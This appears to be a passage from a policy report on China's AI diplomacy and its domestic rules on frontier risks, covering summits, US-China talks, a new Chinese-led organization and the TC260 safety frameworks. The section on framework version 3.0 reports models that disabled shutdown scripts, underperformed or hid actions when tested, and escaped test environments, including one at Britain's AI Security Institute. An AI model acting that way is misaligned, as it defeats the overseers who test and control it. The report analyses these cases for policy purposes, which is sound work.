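- China pushes hardest for international rules on what it regulates most at home, such as labels on synthetic content, even where this wins it little influence.

### What China has signed and refused

The table covers China's main diplomatic acts on AI since 2023. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

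| Date | Text or meeting | Legal status | China's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | Non-binding | Endorsed |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China's own policy statement | Issued |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding | Signed |
| May 2024 | US–China talks, Geneva | Talks with no joint commitments | Took part |
| May 2024 | Seoul AI summit, ministers' statement | Non-binding | Attended, did not sign |
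| July 2024 | UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Recommendation | Sponsored |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint for action, Seoul | Non-binding | Attended, did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Xi–Biden statement on nuclear weapons | Political statement | Agreed |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | Non-binding | Signed |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China's own policy statement | Issued |
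| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Creates UN bodies, sets no duties for developers | Joined the consensus |
| February 2026 | REAIM declaration, A Coruña | Non-binding | Did not endorse |
| February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit declaration | Non-binding | Endorsed |
| July 2026 | Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | Signed, then ratified in November |
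| September 2026 | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement | Agreed |

Only one of these is a treaty, and its published aims concern cooperation, not limits on developers. The record is good evidence of what China will sign, but it contains no case of China accepting or refusing a binding limit on frontier AI.

The summits still allow a partial test. At Bletchley Park in England, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in recognizing that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China's own rules at the time dealt mainly with content, so they would not have led anyone to expect it to sign. Six months later, at the follow-up summit in Seoul, China did not sign the ministers' statement. Domestic rules explain this even less well, because they had moved slightly towards frontier risks in February 2024, when TC260 added its note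 on long-term dangers such as biological weapons.

The Seoul statement went further than the Bletchley one by committing ministers to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. A government willing to share a general concern might well be unwilling to help set a limit that its own companies could exceed. But this is an inference, and the choice of host or the wording of another passage may have mattered more.

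The Paris summit fits the interest view well. The United States and Britain refused to sign its statement, so China could present itself as the more cooperative power by signing, while giving up almost nothing. But both China and the United States endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, so China evidently also signs when doing so does not embarrass Washington.

China endorsed only the first of the three REAIM documents on military AI, though none was binding, so it does not sign every agreement that imposes no obligations. The United States also declined to endorse the 2026 declaration. McGuire's account can explain China's two refusals, since military AI is close to the center of the rivalry. An account based on domestic rules can also explain them, because China's civilian AI regulations give it no basis for military commitments. These cases do not help much in choosing between the two accounts.

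The nuclear statement supports this case. In Lima in November 2024, two months after China declined the REAIM blueprint, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. No published Chinese AI rule deals with nuclear command, so the statement shows that Xi can commit before China has domestic rules on a subject if it matters enough to him. It is much weaker evidence about frontier AI, because it has no provision for checking compliance and does not slow anyone's research. McGuire also calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because he knows of no other military field in which both sides would forgo AI's advantages.

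### Chips and the failure in Geneva

McGuire's main evidence is the Geneva dialogue of May 2024. By his account, the United States sent technical experts to explain which risks the two countries shared most, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes the meeting similarly.

Asia Society mainly blames a lack of institutions with both technical knowledge and authority. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a government might send diplomats either to talk about chips or because it has no agency for testing frontier models. It also matters that McGuire and Singer are both American and are describing a single meeting.

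Chinese suspicions mirror McGuire's. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always stay under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing describes export controls. China's leaders may fear dangerous AI and still suspect that an American safety proposal is meant to keep them behind.

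McGuire sees three ways to change China's mind. In the earlier formula, China gains from a treaty if *B* (other countries' restraint) exceeds *C* (the cost of carrying out its own duties) plus *S* (the strategic cost). His three options translate roughly as follows:

1. *Loosen the export controls.* China catches up, so a treaty no longer fixes it in second place, and *S* falls. McGuire rejects this because it relies on China's goodwill afterwards.
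2. *Tighten the controls.* The US lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. American models look more threatening to Beijing, so limits on them are worth more, and *B* rises. This is his preference.
3. *Wait for a disaster.* A crisis frightens China's leaders into valuing safety more, and *B* rises. McGuire thinks this gambles on a catastrophe.

None of these options affects *C*, the cost that better domestic regulation reduces. If McGuire is right about the size of the other two terms, it makes sense for him to ignore the CAC.

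But his preferred option has a problem. A treaty that limits both countries also freezes the gap between them, and a larger gap is worse for China. Tighter controls could widen that gap and so raise *S* along with *B*. Suppose *B* is 6, *C* is 1 and *S* is 8, in arbitrary units, so that China stays out. If pressure raises *B* to 10 and *S* stays at 8, China should join. If *S* also rises to 12, China is no closer to joining.

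The controls might also fail to widen the gap. Asia Times reported before the September summit that Chinese commentators mostly believe more curbs will only speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency. McGuire thinks they underestimate China's dependence. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as US firms do, and he attributes much of what Chinese companies have achieved to loopholes in the controls.

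There is also a tension in his argument about cheating. He says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but that China would comply with a later one because it would fear detection by superior American models. AI might solve the verification problem that he considers impossible now, but his strategy depends on it doing so.

Singer also rejects trading chips for safety promises, so he and McGuire disagree less about policy than about how far Chinese views have moved. He points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tested for extreme risks and got results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark considered similar to his own company's. Singer wants the two governments to start by sharing testing methods, such as how to organize a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They would withhold some things, including techniques for extracting sensitive data from models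 and specialist biological knowledge.

### The talks of 2026

The timing of the new talks supports the interest view, because an American model seems to have done more to bring them about than any Chinese regulation. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives much of the credit to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict its release in April 2026. AI had not clearly returned to the two governments' public agenda since Geneva, but within weeks of the model's restricted release, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue.

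Beijing had other reasons to want a good summit. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judges that China, under economic pressure at home, was trying to forestall new US tariffs and export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue then took place in September as part of a round of trade consultations. That setting makes it easier for either side to link safety to trade or chips. However, it is weak evidence of Chinese motives because it also suited Washington, whose public spokesman on the talks has been Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

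The Commerce Ministry's public account of that round lists tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment among the subjects, but not chip controls. During Xi's state visit a few days later, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). So China agreed to more safety talks without any announced concession on chips. This is evidence against the view that China talks about safety only to get technology, but it is weak because agreeing to talk requires little of China and the two sides could have a private understanding.

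The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", its current name for all AI, and China's State Council called it AI. Both texts mention exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither defines "incident" or requires a government to report anything. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

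On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue's agenda would include how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, the next round had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

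Trump and Xi then took opposing positions at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He had made a similar appeal at the White House in September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

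Xi's calls for safeguards do not show that China is ready for a treaty and the United States is the only obstacle. He can make them at no risk while the American president promises to block safeguards, because nobody will ask China to accept a limit in return. But McGuire cannot point to a binding offer that China has refused, and his prediction about what China would do with one remains untested.

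### The UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's interest in leading developing countries explains part of the record that rivalry over chips does not. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a China-sponsored resolution that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia also chair a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure. In its 2025 action plan, China calls the UN the "main channel" for AI governance.

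The UN suits China partly because most of its members are developing countries. The two newest UN bodies on AI also place few demands on governments. The scientific panel's 40 experts assess evidence but may not prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion. In the General Assembly's February 2026 vote on the panel's members, China voted in favor and the United States voted against. Basu argues that Washington has made China's task easier by cutting its budget for cyber diplomacy and leaving several international bodies. At the New Delhi summit, also in February, the US delegation promoted American chips and models.

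The World AI Cooperation Organization is the most ambitious product of this diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation and global governance and help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

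China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organization stands outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Vietnam, Iran, Togo and others signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify.

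Chinese officials have been open about the organization's purpose. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called it a response to the Global South. Yicai reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in November it would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. Xi has also promised them 5,000 training places over five years. Members can expect courses, contacts and perhaps infrastructure. China gets the headquarters, a large say in the agenda and a group of states that may support its positions elsewhere. Basu expected China to build a consensus in the organization and then take it to the UN.

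So China will bind itself quickly when a treaty brings it influence and imposes few burdens. The organization could take up frontier safety later, since safety is among its aims. But China is the only founder named in these reports that is home to a leading frontier developer. A training limit that applied only to members would not cover the American companies that China would most want to restrain.

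Whether China is winning over developing countries is less clear. In May 2026 Basu wrote that they had not backed the new organization, but many signed up within two months. He may still be right in his larger point that these governments accept Chinese products and training without adopting China's ideas about state control. Several of them also work closely with the United States and Europe.

Basu attributes more influence to domestic policy than McGuire does. He thinks China wants global norms to mirror the state control it practises at home, and the reference to sovereignty in the 2024 resolution fits this. On this reading, China's domestic system affects its diplomacy mostly through the principle that each government decides what its citizens may see, and much less through the registry and the filing procedure.

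### The China AI Safety and Development Association

If China's leaders were preparing to accept limits on frontier AI, they would need a body that could test models and speak for the state. Their closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions.

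The association's Chinese name means "network", which is more accurate. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Some members test models, but not on the association's behalf. The association can advise the government, but nothing in the study indicates that it can order a test, delay a release or commit China to anything. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* found that it had no secretariat or executive body.

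Even the body's link to the state is vague. Its leaders say the government supports it, and an official of the state planning agency has publicly confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers, but nobody has published the terms. This may be deliberate, since the government can listen to or ignore a body with no formal powers as it likes.

At Bletchley in 2023, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models, and some Chinese experts began to want one for China. In July 2024 a meeting of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions and websites, hoping to become the national institute. Making the association a network spared the government from choosing between them. Other countries' institutes had meanwhile formed an international group without China, and DigiChina's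 *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents the association as an attempt to join it.

Much of this supports the interest view. Singer and his co-authors conclude that the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the association's design let China do so without imposing binding safety requirements on Chinese developers.

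But the people who built the association had motives of their own. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, has signed international statements on extreme risks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the association's main public voice. The association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer and his co-authors took a speech by Xi as a sign that the association might be influencing the leadership.

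This complicates the idea that leaders decide what serves China's interests and everyone else carries out their decisions. A declaration that required almost nothing of China put its scientists in contact with foreign testing institutes, and 15 months later China had its own, however weak. Here diplomacy changed domestic institutions, the reverse of what the optimists describe. American policy has made such contact harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organizations. The listing does not ban scientific discussion, but AI Frontiers expects it to discourage Americans from taking part.

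### Which motive fits best

No single motive explains the whole record, as a comparison of the most telling episodes shows.

| Episode | Domestic rules | Rivalry and chip controls | Leading developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing at Bletchley, then not at Seoul | Poor fit | Possible | Poor fit |
| Complaints about chips in Geneva | Poor fit | Strong fit | Poor fit |
| Nuclear statement with Biden | Poor fit | Good fit, as a way to avoid disaster | Poor fit |
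| World AI Cooperation Organization | Weak fit | Partial fit | Strong fit |
| Testing before deployment on the 2026 agenda | Possible | Possible | Poor fit |

Rivalry best explains how China deals with the United States, and its effort to lead developing countries best explains what it does at the UN and in Shanghai. Domestic rules are the worst predictor of *whether* China signs. There is no clear case of a new Chinese regulation being followed by a matching international commitment.

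The comparison is weaker evidence against the optimists than it looks, because China's domestic rules have never had a proper chance to affect what it signs. A government's ability to comply can influence its decision only when complying is difficult, and the Bletchley Declaration could be carried out without inspectors and the nuclear statement without a registry.

Genuine concern about AI may also play a bigger part than the table suggests. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. A leader can want both to avoid a catastrophe and to beat the Americans, and it would be hard to tell from his diplomats' behaviour which he wants more.

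### Whether to sign, and what to offer

The best reply to the interest view accepts most of it. Leaders decide whether to make a commitment, and domestic rules and institutions affect what they can credibly offer. In symbols:

P(commitment) = P(leaders want it) × P(China can make a credible offer, if they do)

Suppose better regulation raises the chance that China makes a commitment, if its leaders want one, from 50% to 90%. If there is only a 10% chance that they want one, the overall chance of a commitment rises by four percentage points, from 5% to 9%. If there is an 80% chance that they want one, it rises by 32 points, from 40% to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how McGuire and the optimists can both be partly right, because domestic capacity matters a great deal only once the leaders are interested.

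There are signs that domestic rules shape the content of China's proposals. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing based on risk and for managing AI by tier and category. The Interim Measures had used similar language about tiers and categories three months earlier. Bessent named assessment before deployment as a subject for the new dialogue, and Chinese officials already carry out such assessments, though mostly of content.

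McGuire's side can answer that the second probability is not fixed, because Xi could order ministries to write the rules and laboratories to lend their experts if he wanted a treaty badly enough. This is convincing for paperwork, which China produces fast, but less so for skills that take years to build, such as judging whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, or for a record of honest reporting that other governments would trust.

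The incident channel should provide an early test, because it is a small commitment that still needs people to carry it out. Two presidents can agree on a hotline quickly, but it works only if a Chinese developer tells an agency that its model has escaped control or helped in an attack. An official there must then understand the report, judge it serious and have permission to warn Washington while the facts are still embarrassing and incomplete.

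## How far Chinese rules now reach frontier risks

The incident channel with Washington depends on reports from developers, but no Chinese rule clearly requires developers to tell officials when an unreleased model escapes control or proves dangerous. Regulators and their advisers have written about such risks in growing detail since 2024, but almost all of that detail is in guidance or company pledges.

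| Document | Frontier risks covered | Who has duties | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended in 2025 | AI risks in general; intrusion into networks | The state under the AI article; network operators under older articles | None under the AI article; fines and other penalties under the older ones |
| Measures on human-like AI (2026) | Emotional dependence, which overlaps with manipulation | Providers of services to the public | Liability for the provider |
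| AI ethics review measures (2026) | None by name; risks to behaviour, emotions and health | Organizations whose AI work may raise ethical risks | Unclear; heavy penalties would need a higher law |
| **Guidance** | | | |
| Long-term risk note in TC260-003 (2024, since dropped) | AI that copies itself, malware, biological and chemical weapons | Companies, but with no set test | None of its own |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks (2024, 2025, 2026) | Loss of control, weapons, cyber attacks | Nobody | None |
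| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | None explicitly; AI security incidents in general | Nobody | None |
| Guidelines on AI agents (2026) | "Operational loss of control" | Developers and users | None of their own |
| **Voluntary** | | | |
| Chinese companies' safety commitments (2024, expanded in 2025) | Frontier risks, since 2025 | Signatories | Damage to reputation |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Severe risks that each company defines | Signatories, including Zhipu | Damage to reputation |
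| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | Cyber attacks, biological threats, manipulation, loss of control | Developers that adopt it | None |

### The Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law has higher legal rank than anything else in the table. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, some members of the NPC Standing Committee, local governments and members of the public wanted the revision to address the rapid growth of AI. The committee passed the revision on 28 October 2025 with a new Article 20 on AI. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the article provides for state support for research on AI theory and algorithms and for the infrastructure AI needs. It also provides for better ethical norms and closer monitoring and assessment of risks.

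Article 20 assigns all of these tasks to the state, so developers cannot break it and regulators cannot fine anyone under it. *AI Safety in China* also points out that the article does not directly address specific dangers such as AI-enabled cyber attacks.

The rest of the amendment may matter more. The Library of Congress reports in *China* (2026) that the amendment raises fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and extends the law's reach abroad. Those duties apply to network operators, a category broad enough to include any large AI developer, whether or not the public can use its models. Operators must protect their systems from intrusion and report security incidents. If thieves stole the weights of an unreleased model from a Chinese laboratory, the developer would probably have to report the theft, and regulators could punish the developer for poor security.

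This is the clearest binding protection Chinese law gives a frontier model in internal use, but it protects the model the same way it would protect a customer database. A developer with excellent network security could comply fully while training a model that was very good at designing pathogens.

### Human-like AI and ethics review

China's newest binding rules on AI services cover chatbots that act like people. Consultation on the December 2025 draft closed on 25 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). The final measures, from the CAC and four other agencies, took effect on 15 July, and their stated aims include protecting national security and the public interest (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026). They limit how models may behave and make providers liable if they do not comply (Duball, *China's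 regulation on AI companions takes force*).

These measures overlap with one risk on the European Union's list, harmful manipulation, because a chatbot that can make a lonely person depend on it has some of the skills a model would need to manipulate people. But the measures protect users of services offered to the public, so they are poorly suited to a case where a model in a laboratory persuades an engineer to switch off its monitoring.

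The measures also show that the CAC is still willing to write binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had described the agency as in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and as keeping its influence through yearly frameworks instead. The CAC made an exception for a subject that directly affects families, but has not yet done so for dangerous capabilities.

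The ethics review measures of 20 March 2026 have received less attention but could reach further. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they require organizations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees and carry out reviews. Certain high-risk activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. On this description, the duty covers an organization's activities whether or not the public can use the result, so a developer that trained a model only for its own research might have to review it.

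How much this adds to frontier safety depends on how officials interpret "ethical risks". A project to improve a model's knowledge of viruses could plausibly qualify because it affects health. A model that writes better code each month and might eventually automate AI research is harder to fit under the term. The committee would also belong to the developer whose work it reviews, and might have no one able to judge whether a model gives real help with a weapon.

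### The national AI law

A national AI law could settle many of these questions, but officials have been promising one since 2023. The legislative plans for 2025 kept it on the agenda but didn't prioritize it, according to AI Safety in China. In March 2026 the head of the legislature, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The preface to the State Council's May plan mentioned comprehensive AI legislation, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists finance, childcare and healthcare security among the subjects of the legislature's planned bills, but not AI.

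The most recent promise came on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a basic, comprehensive AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin confirmed that China still had no national law specific to AI. On 6 November the Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica, Xinhua reported.

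Officials' wording has become a little firmer, from researching legislation in March to speeding it up in November. Wang's promise of safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI is especially relevant to unreleased models, because the life cycle includes training and internal testing, which the Interim Measures leave out. But a developer could ignore these standards and norms unless the law made them compulsory.

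Academics have proposed plenty of text for such a law, including a draft that scholars at Zhejiang University published in October, according to Caixin. Geopolitechs doubts that these debates have much influence on policy, and the law's slow progress supports that view.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260's AI Safety Governance Frameworks contain most of the official writing on frontier risks, but companies do not have to file anything under them. One of the first official mentions, a note on long-term risks in the standard TC260-003, had more practical force. The note set no test, but every company that assessed itself against the standard for a filing would have come across it. TC260 later dropped the note, which moved frontier risks further from enforceable duties.

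TC260 released the first framework in September 2024. The committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0, released a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The Carnegie Endowment found that it also paid more attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and included a risk-grading scheme that regulators in each sector could adapt. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported.

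Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The biggest change is that TC260 now describes some loss-of-control behaviour as something that has already happened. Citing industry reports, it gives three kinds of example:

- Models told to shut down kept working, in some cases by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
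- Models that recognized a test deliberately did worse or hid what they had done.
- Models broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

TC260 had recent examples involving Chinese models. The Straits Times reports that in August Kimi K3, a model from the developer Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The new version also covers threats to models before release, listing the theft of weights and the hijacking of training runs among the dangers to computing facilities. TC260 warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might decide on its own to attack another system, and calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic AI risks.

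The grading scheme in 3.0 may be the most useful part for a future rule. TC260 wants to grade risks by how AI is used, how widely it is used and how intelligent the system is. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms don't include the last criterion. If a ministry adopted that criterion in a binding rule, a powerful model could face stricter duties than a weak one with far more users.

The frameworks are partly diplomatic documents. TC260 wrote the first one to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 policy statement, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a report by a European standards expert based in China. Version 3.0 includes a full English text and recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for international work. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips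 and software. Because Chinese diplomacy shaped this guidance, it is weak evidence that domestic regulation is pushing China towards a treaty.

A foreign negotiator could still use version 3.0. It gives both sides an official Chinese description of deception, resistance to shutdown and autonomous cyber attacks, which would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss these risks as American inventions.

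How seriously the leadership takes frontier risks is less certain. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026 included his first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary. The same analysis expresses doubt that this shows concern about alignment (making a model's goals match what people want) as foreign safety researchers use the term. It cites Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as a possible clue to what he meant. TC260 makes the same distinction and lists models that deceive their testers among the inherent risks, so Xi may have had faults in the models themselves in mind.

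Other state bodies have been less worried. AI Safety in China reported that the industry ministry's think tank acknowledged the risk of loss of control in a safety report but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. China's security services also have reasons to focus on foreign AI first. On 13 September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. That fear could lead China to improve its defences without placing new limits on Chinese developers.

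### Emergencies and agents

The Party has begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. At a Politburo study session in February 2025, it placed AI risks under public security, alongside disaster prevention and food and drug safety, according to AI Safety in China. TC260 issued emergency response guidelines in September, but AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. The guidelines grade incidents, and a ministry could later base a reporting duty on those grades, for example by requiring developers to report every incident above a certain level within a day.

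Guidance on agents is more specific. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines calling on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. These controls are sensible for a model that might escape supervision, but guidelines cannot create penalties.

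Technical standards may provide a way for Chinese rules to reach frontier risks. TC260 now has a working group for AI safety, according to AI Safety in China, and made agent safety one of six priorities for 2026. A report on threats from agents has proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two, on subjects including security testing and cooperation between agents. AI Safety in China found that the report mostly concerned everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. But the report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

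The security standard for agents that China has announced therefore deserves the most attention, because it would be mandatory. If it required a reliable way to stop an agent, China would have an enforceable rule against one form of loss of control. The standard's coverage of agents that developers use in their own research would matter a great deal, because a company may use its most autonomous agents there first.

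### What companies have promised

The 17 companies made their December 2024 safety commitments through an industry alliance whose secretariat is at the industry ministry's think tank. In July 2025 the think tank, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others presented an expanded version of the commitments in Shanghai. It added the prevention of frontier risks and international cooperation on safety, IT之家 reported. The think tank planned to work with signatories on disclosure and testing, which could show whether they kept their commitments, but it had no power to punish a company that refused.

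Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, made a more demanding promise when it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. China's government did not sign the ministers' statement at the same summit. Companies that join the commitments agree to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they will stay below them, and not to develop or release a model if they cannot. On paper, Zhipu's pledge therefore covers training as well as release, unlike the Interim Measures.

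In August 2026, Zhipu said its new model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay is an encouraging sign of restraint, but Zhipu chose both its length and the tests. Two weeks is also short for a practically irreversible decision, since nobody can recall downloaded weights. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot update every copy.

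It is unclear whether a binding rule would have stopped Zhipu from publishing the weights at once. The Interim Measures regulate services to the public, and posting weights for download is not obviously such a service. China introduced new export controls on AI in autumn 2026, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

The most detailed Chinese plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. They published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It uses two thresholds for each type of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. Together they create three zones:

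| Zone | What it means | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The model is below the yellow line | Release it normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | It has crossed the yellow line but not the red one | Strengthen safeguards and restrict its release |
| Red | It has crossed the red line | Suspend development, release or both |

Assessors consider the model's abilities, who might cause the harm, and the setting in which the model will operate. Suppose a model can guide an untrained person through most of a dangerous laboratory procedure. Assessors might place it in the yellow zone if the developer lets only a few vetted biologists use it, on computers the developer controls. The same model could fall in the red zone if the developer planned to publish the weights, because anyone could then use it and remove its safeguards.

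This flexibility makes sense, but it leaves room for a company under commercial pressure to assume too readily that its safeguards will hold or that no capable attacker will be interested. A treaty based on similar thresholds would need outsiders to check those assumptions. No Chinese regulator has to act when a model crosses a risk threshold. Concordia AI reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold on its separate risk-monitoring platform, but this had no automatic legal consequence.

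### Is guidance turning into duty?

Chinese rules have moved only a short way towards enforceable duties on frontier risks. TC260 has progressed from describing a hypothetical AI takeover to describing specific, observed failures, and the agent guidelines turned some of these concerns into practical controls. But two years after the first framework, no binding Chinese rule specifically requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities or to stop work because of them.

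The labelling rules show that Chinese regulators can make a vague duty exact fairly quickly. But the labelling duty was binding from the start, and the engineers only had to decide how to carry it out. With frontier risks, the ministries first have to decide whether to impose a duty at all. Such a duty would also cost companies much more than labelling does, because a bad test result could stop a release.

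The main duty before public release is still the generative AI filing, which includes content tests. How the rules apply to models that are never released to the public depends on what goes wrong.

| Event inside a Chinese laboratory | Binding duties that probably apply | What guidance or pledges add |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal an unreleased model's weights | Protect the network and report the incident | Version 3.0 lists this risk |
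| The model breaks into another company's system | General laws against intrusion, though they were written with people in mind | Developers should block the behaviour and recover from it |
| Tests show that the model could help make a biological weapon | Perhaps an ethics review; no clear duty to tell the state or stop work | The Shanghai framework may call for suspending development |
| The model disables its own shutdown script | No clear duty | Version 3.0 describes this behaviour as a challenge to human control |

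The law is strongest on events that resemble ordinary cybersecurity incidents and weakest on the last two events, which a frontier treaty would most need to cover because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

Chinese officials may be able to stop a dangerous AI project without a specific rule. They summoned Toutiao's managers years before the algorithm provisions existed, and few Chinese companies would ignore an order to suspend a project. But officials could read Toutiao's news feed themselves, whereas they would have to learn about a worrying test result inside a laboratory from the developer, a whistleblower or an inspection. Developers currently have no clear duty to report such results to them.

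## How the rules are enforced and what they do to Chinese models

Chinese officials regularly publish figures on approvals, removals and penalties under the rules for public AI services. These figures measure officials' activity more than companies' compliance. Outside researchers have tested how Chinese models respond to political questions and to dangerous requests.

### What the filing counts include

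In 2025, 446 services completed the generative AI filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That brought the total to 748, up from about 300 at the end of 2024. The CAC now publishes new figures every two months. The table's totals for February and April are sums of the published additions.

| Up to | Services filed | Newly filed | Apps registered | Newly registered | Source |
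|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 (whole year) | 435 | 330 (whole year) | MLex |
| February 2026 | 796 | 48 | 481 | 46 | Digital Policy Alert |
| April 2026 | 868 | 72 | 530 | 49 | Digital Policy Alert |
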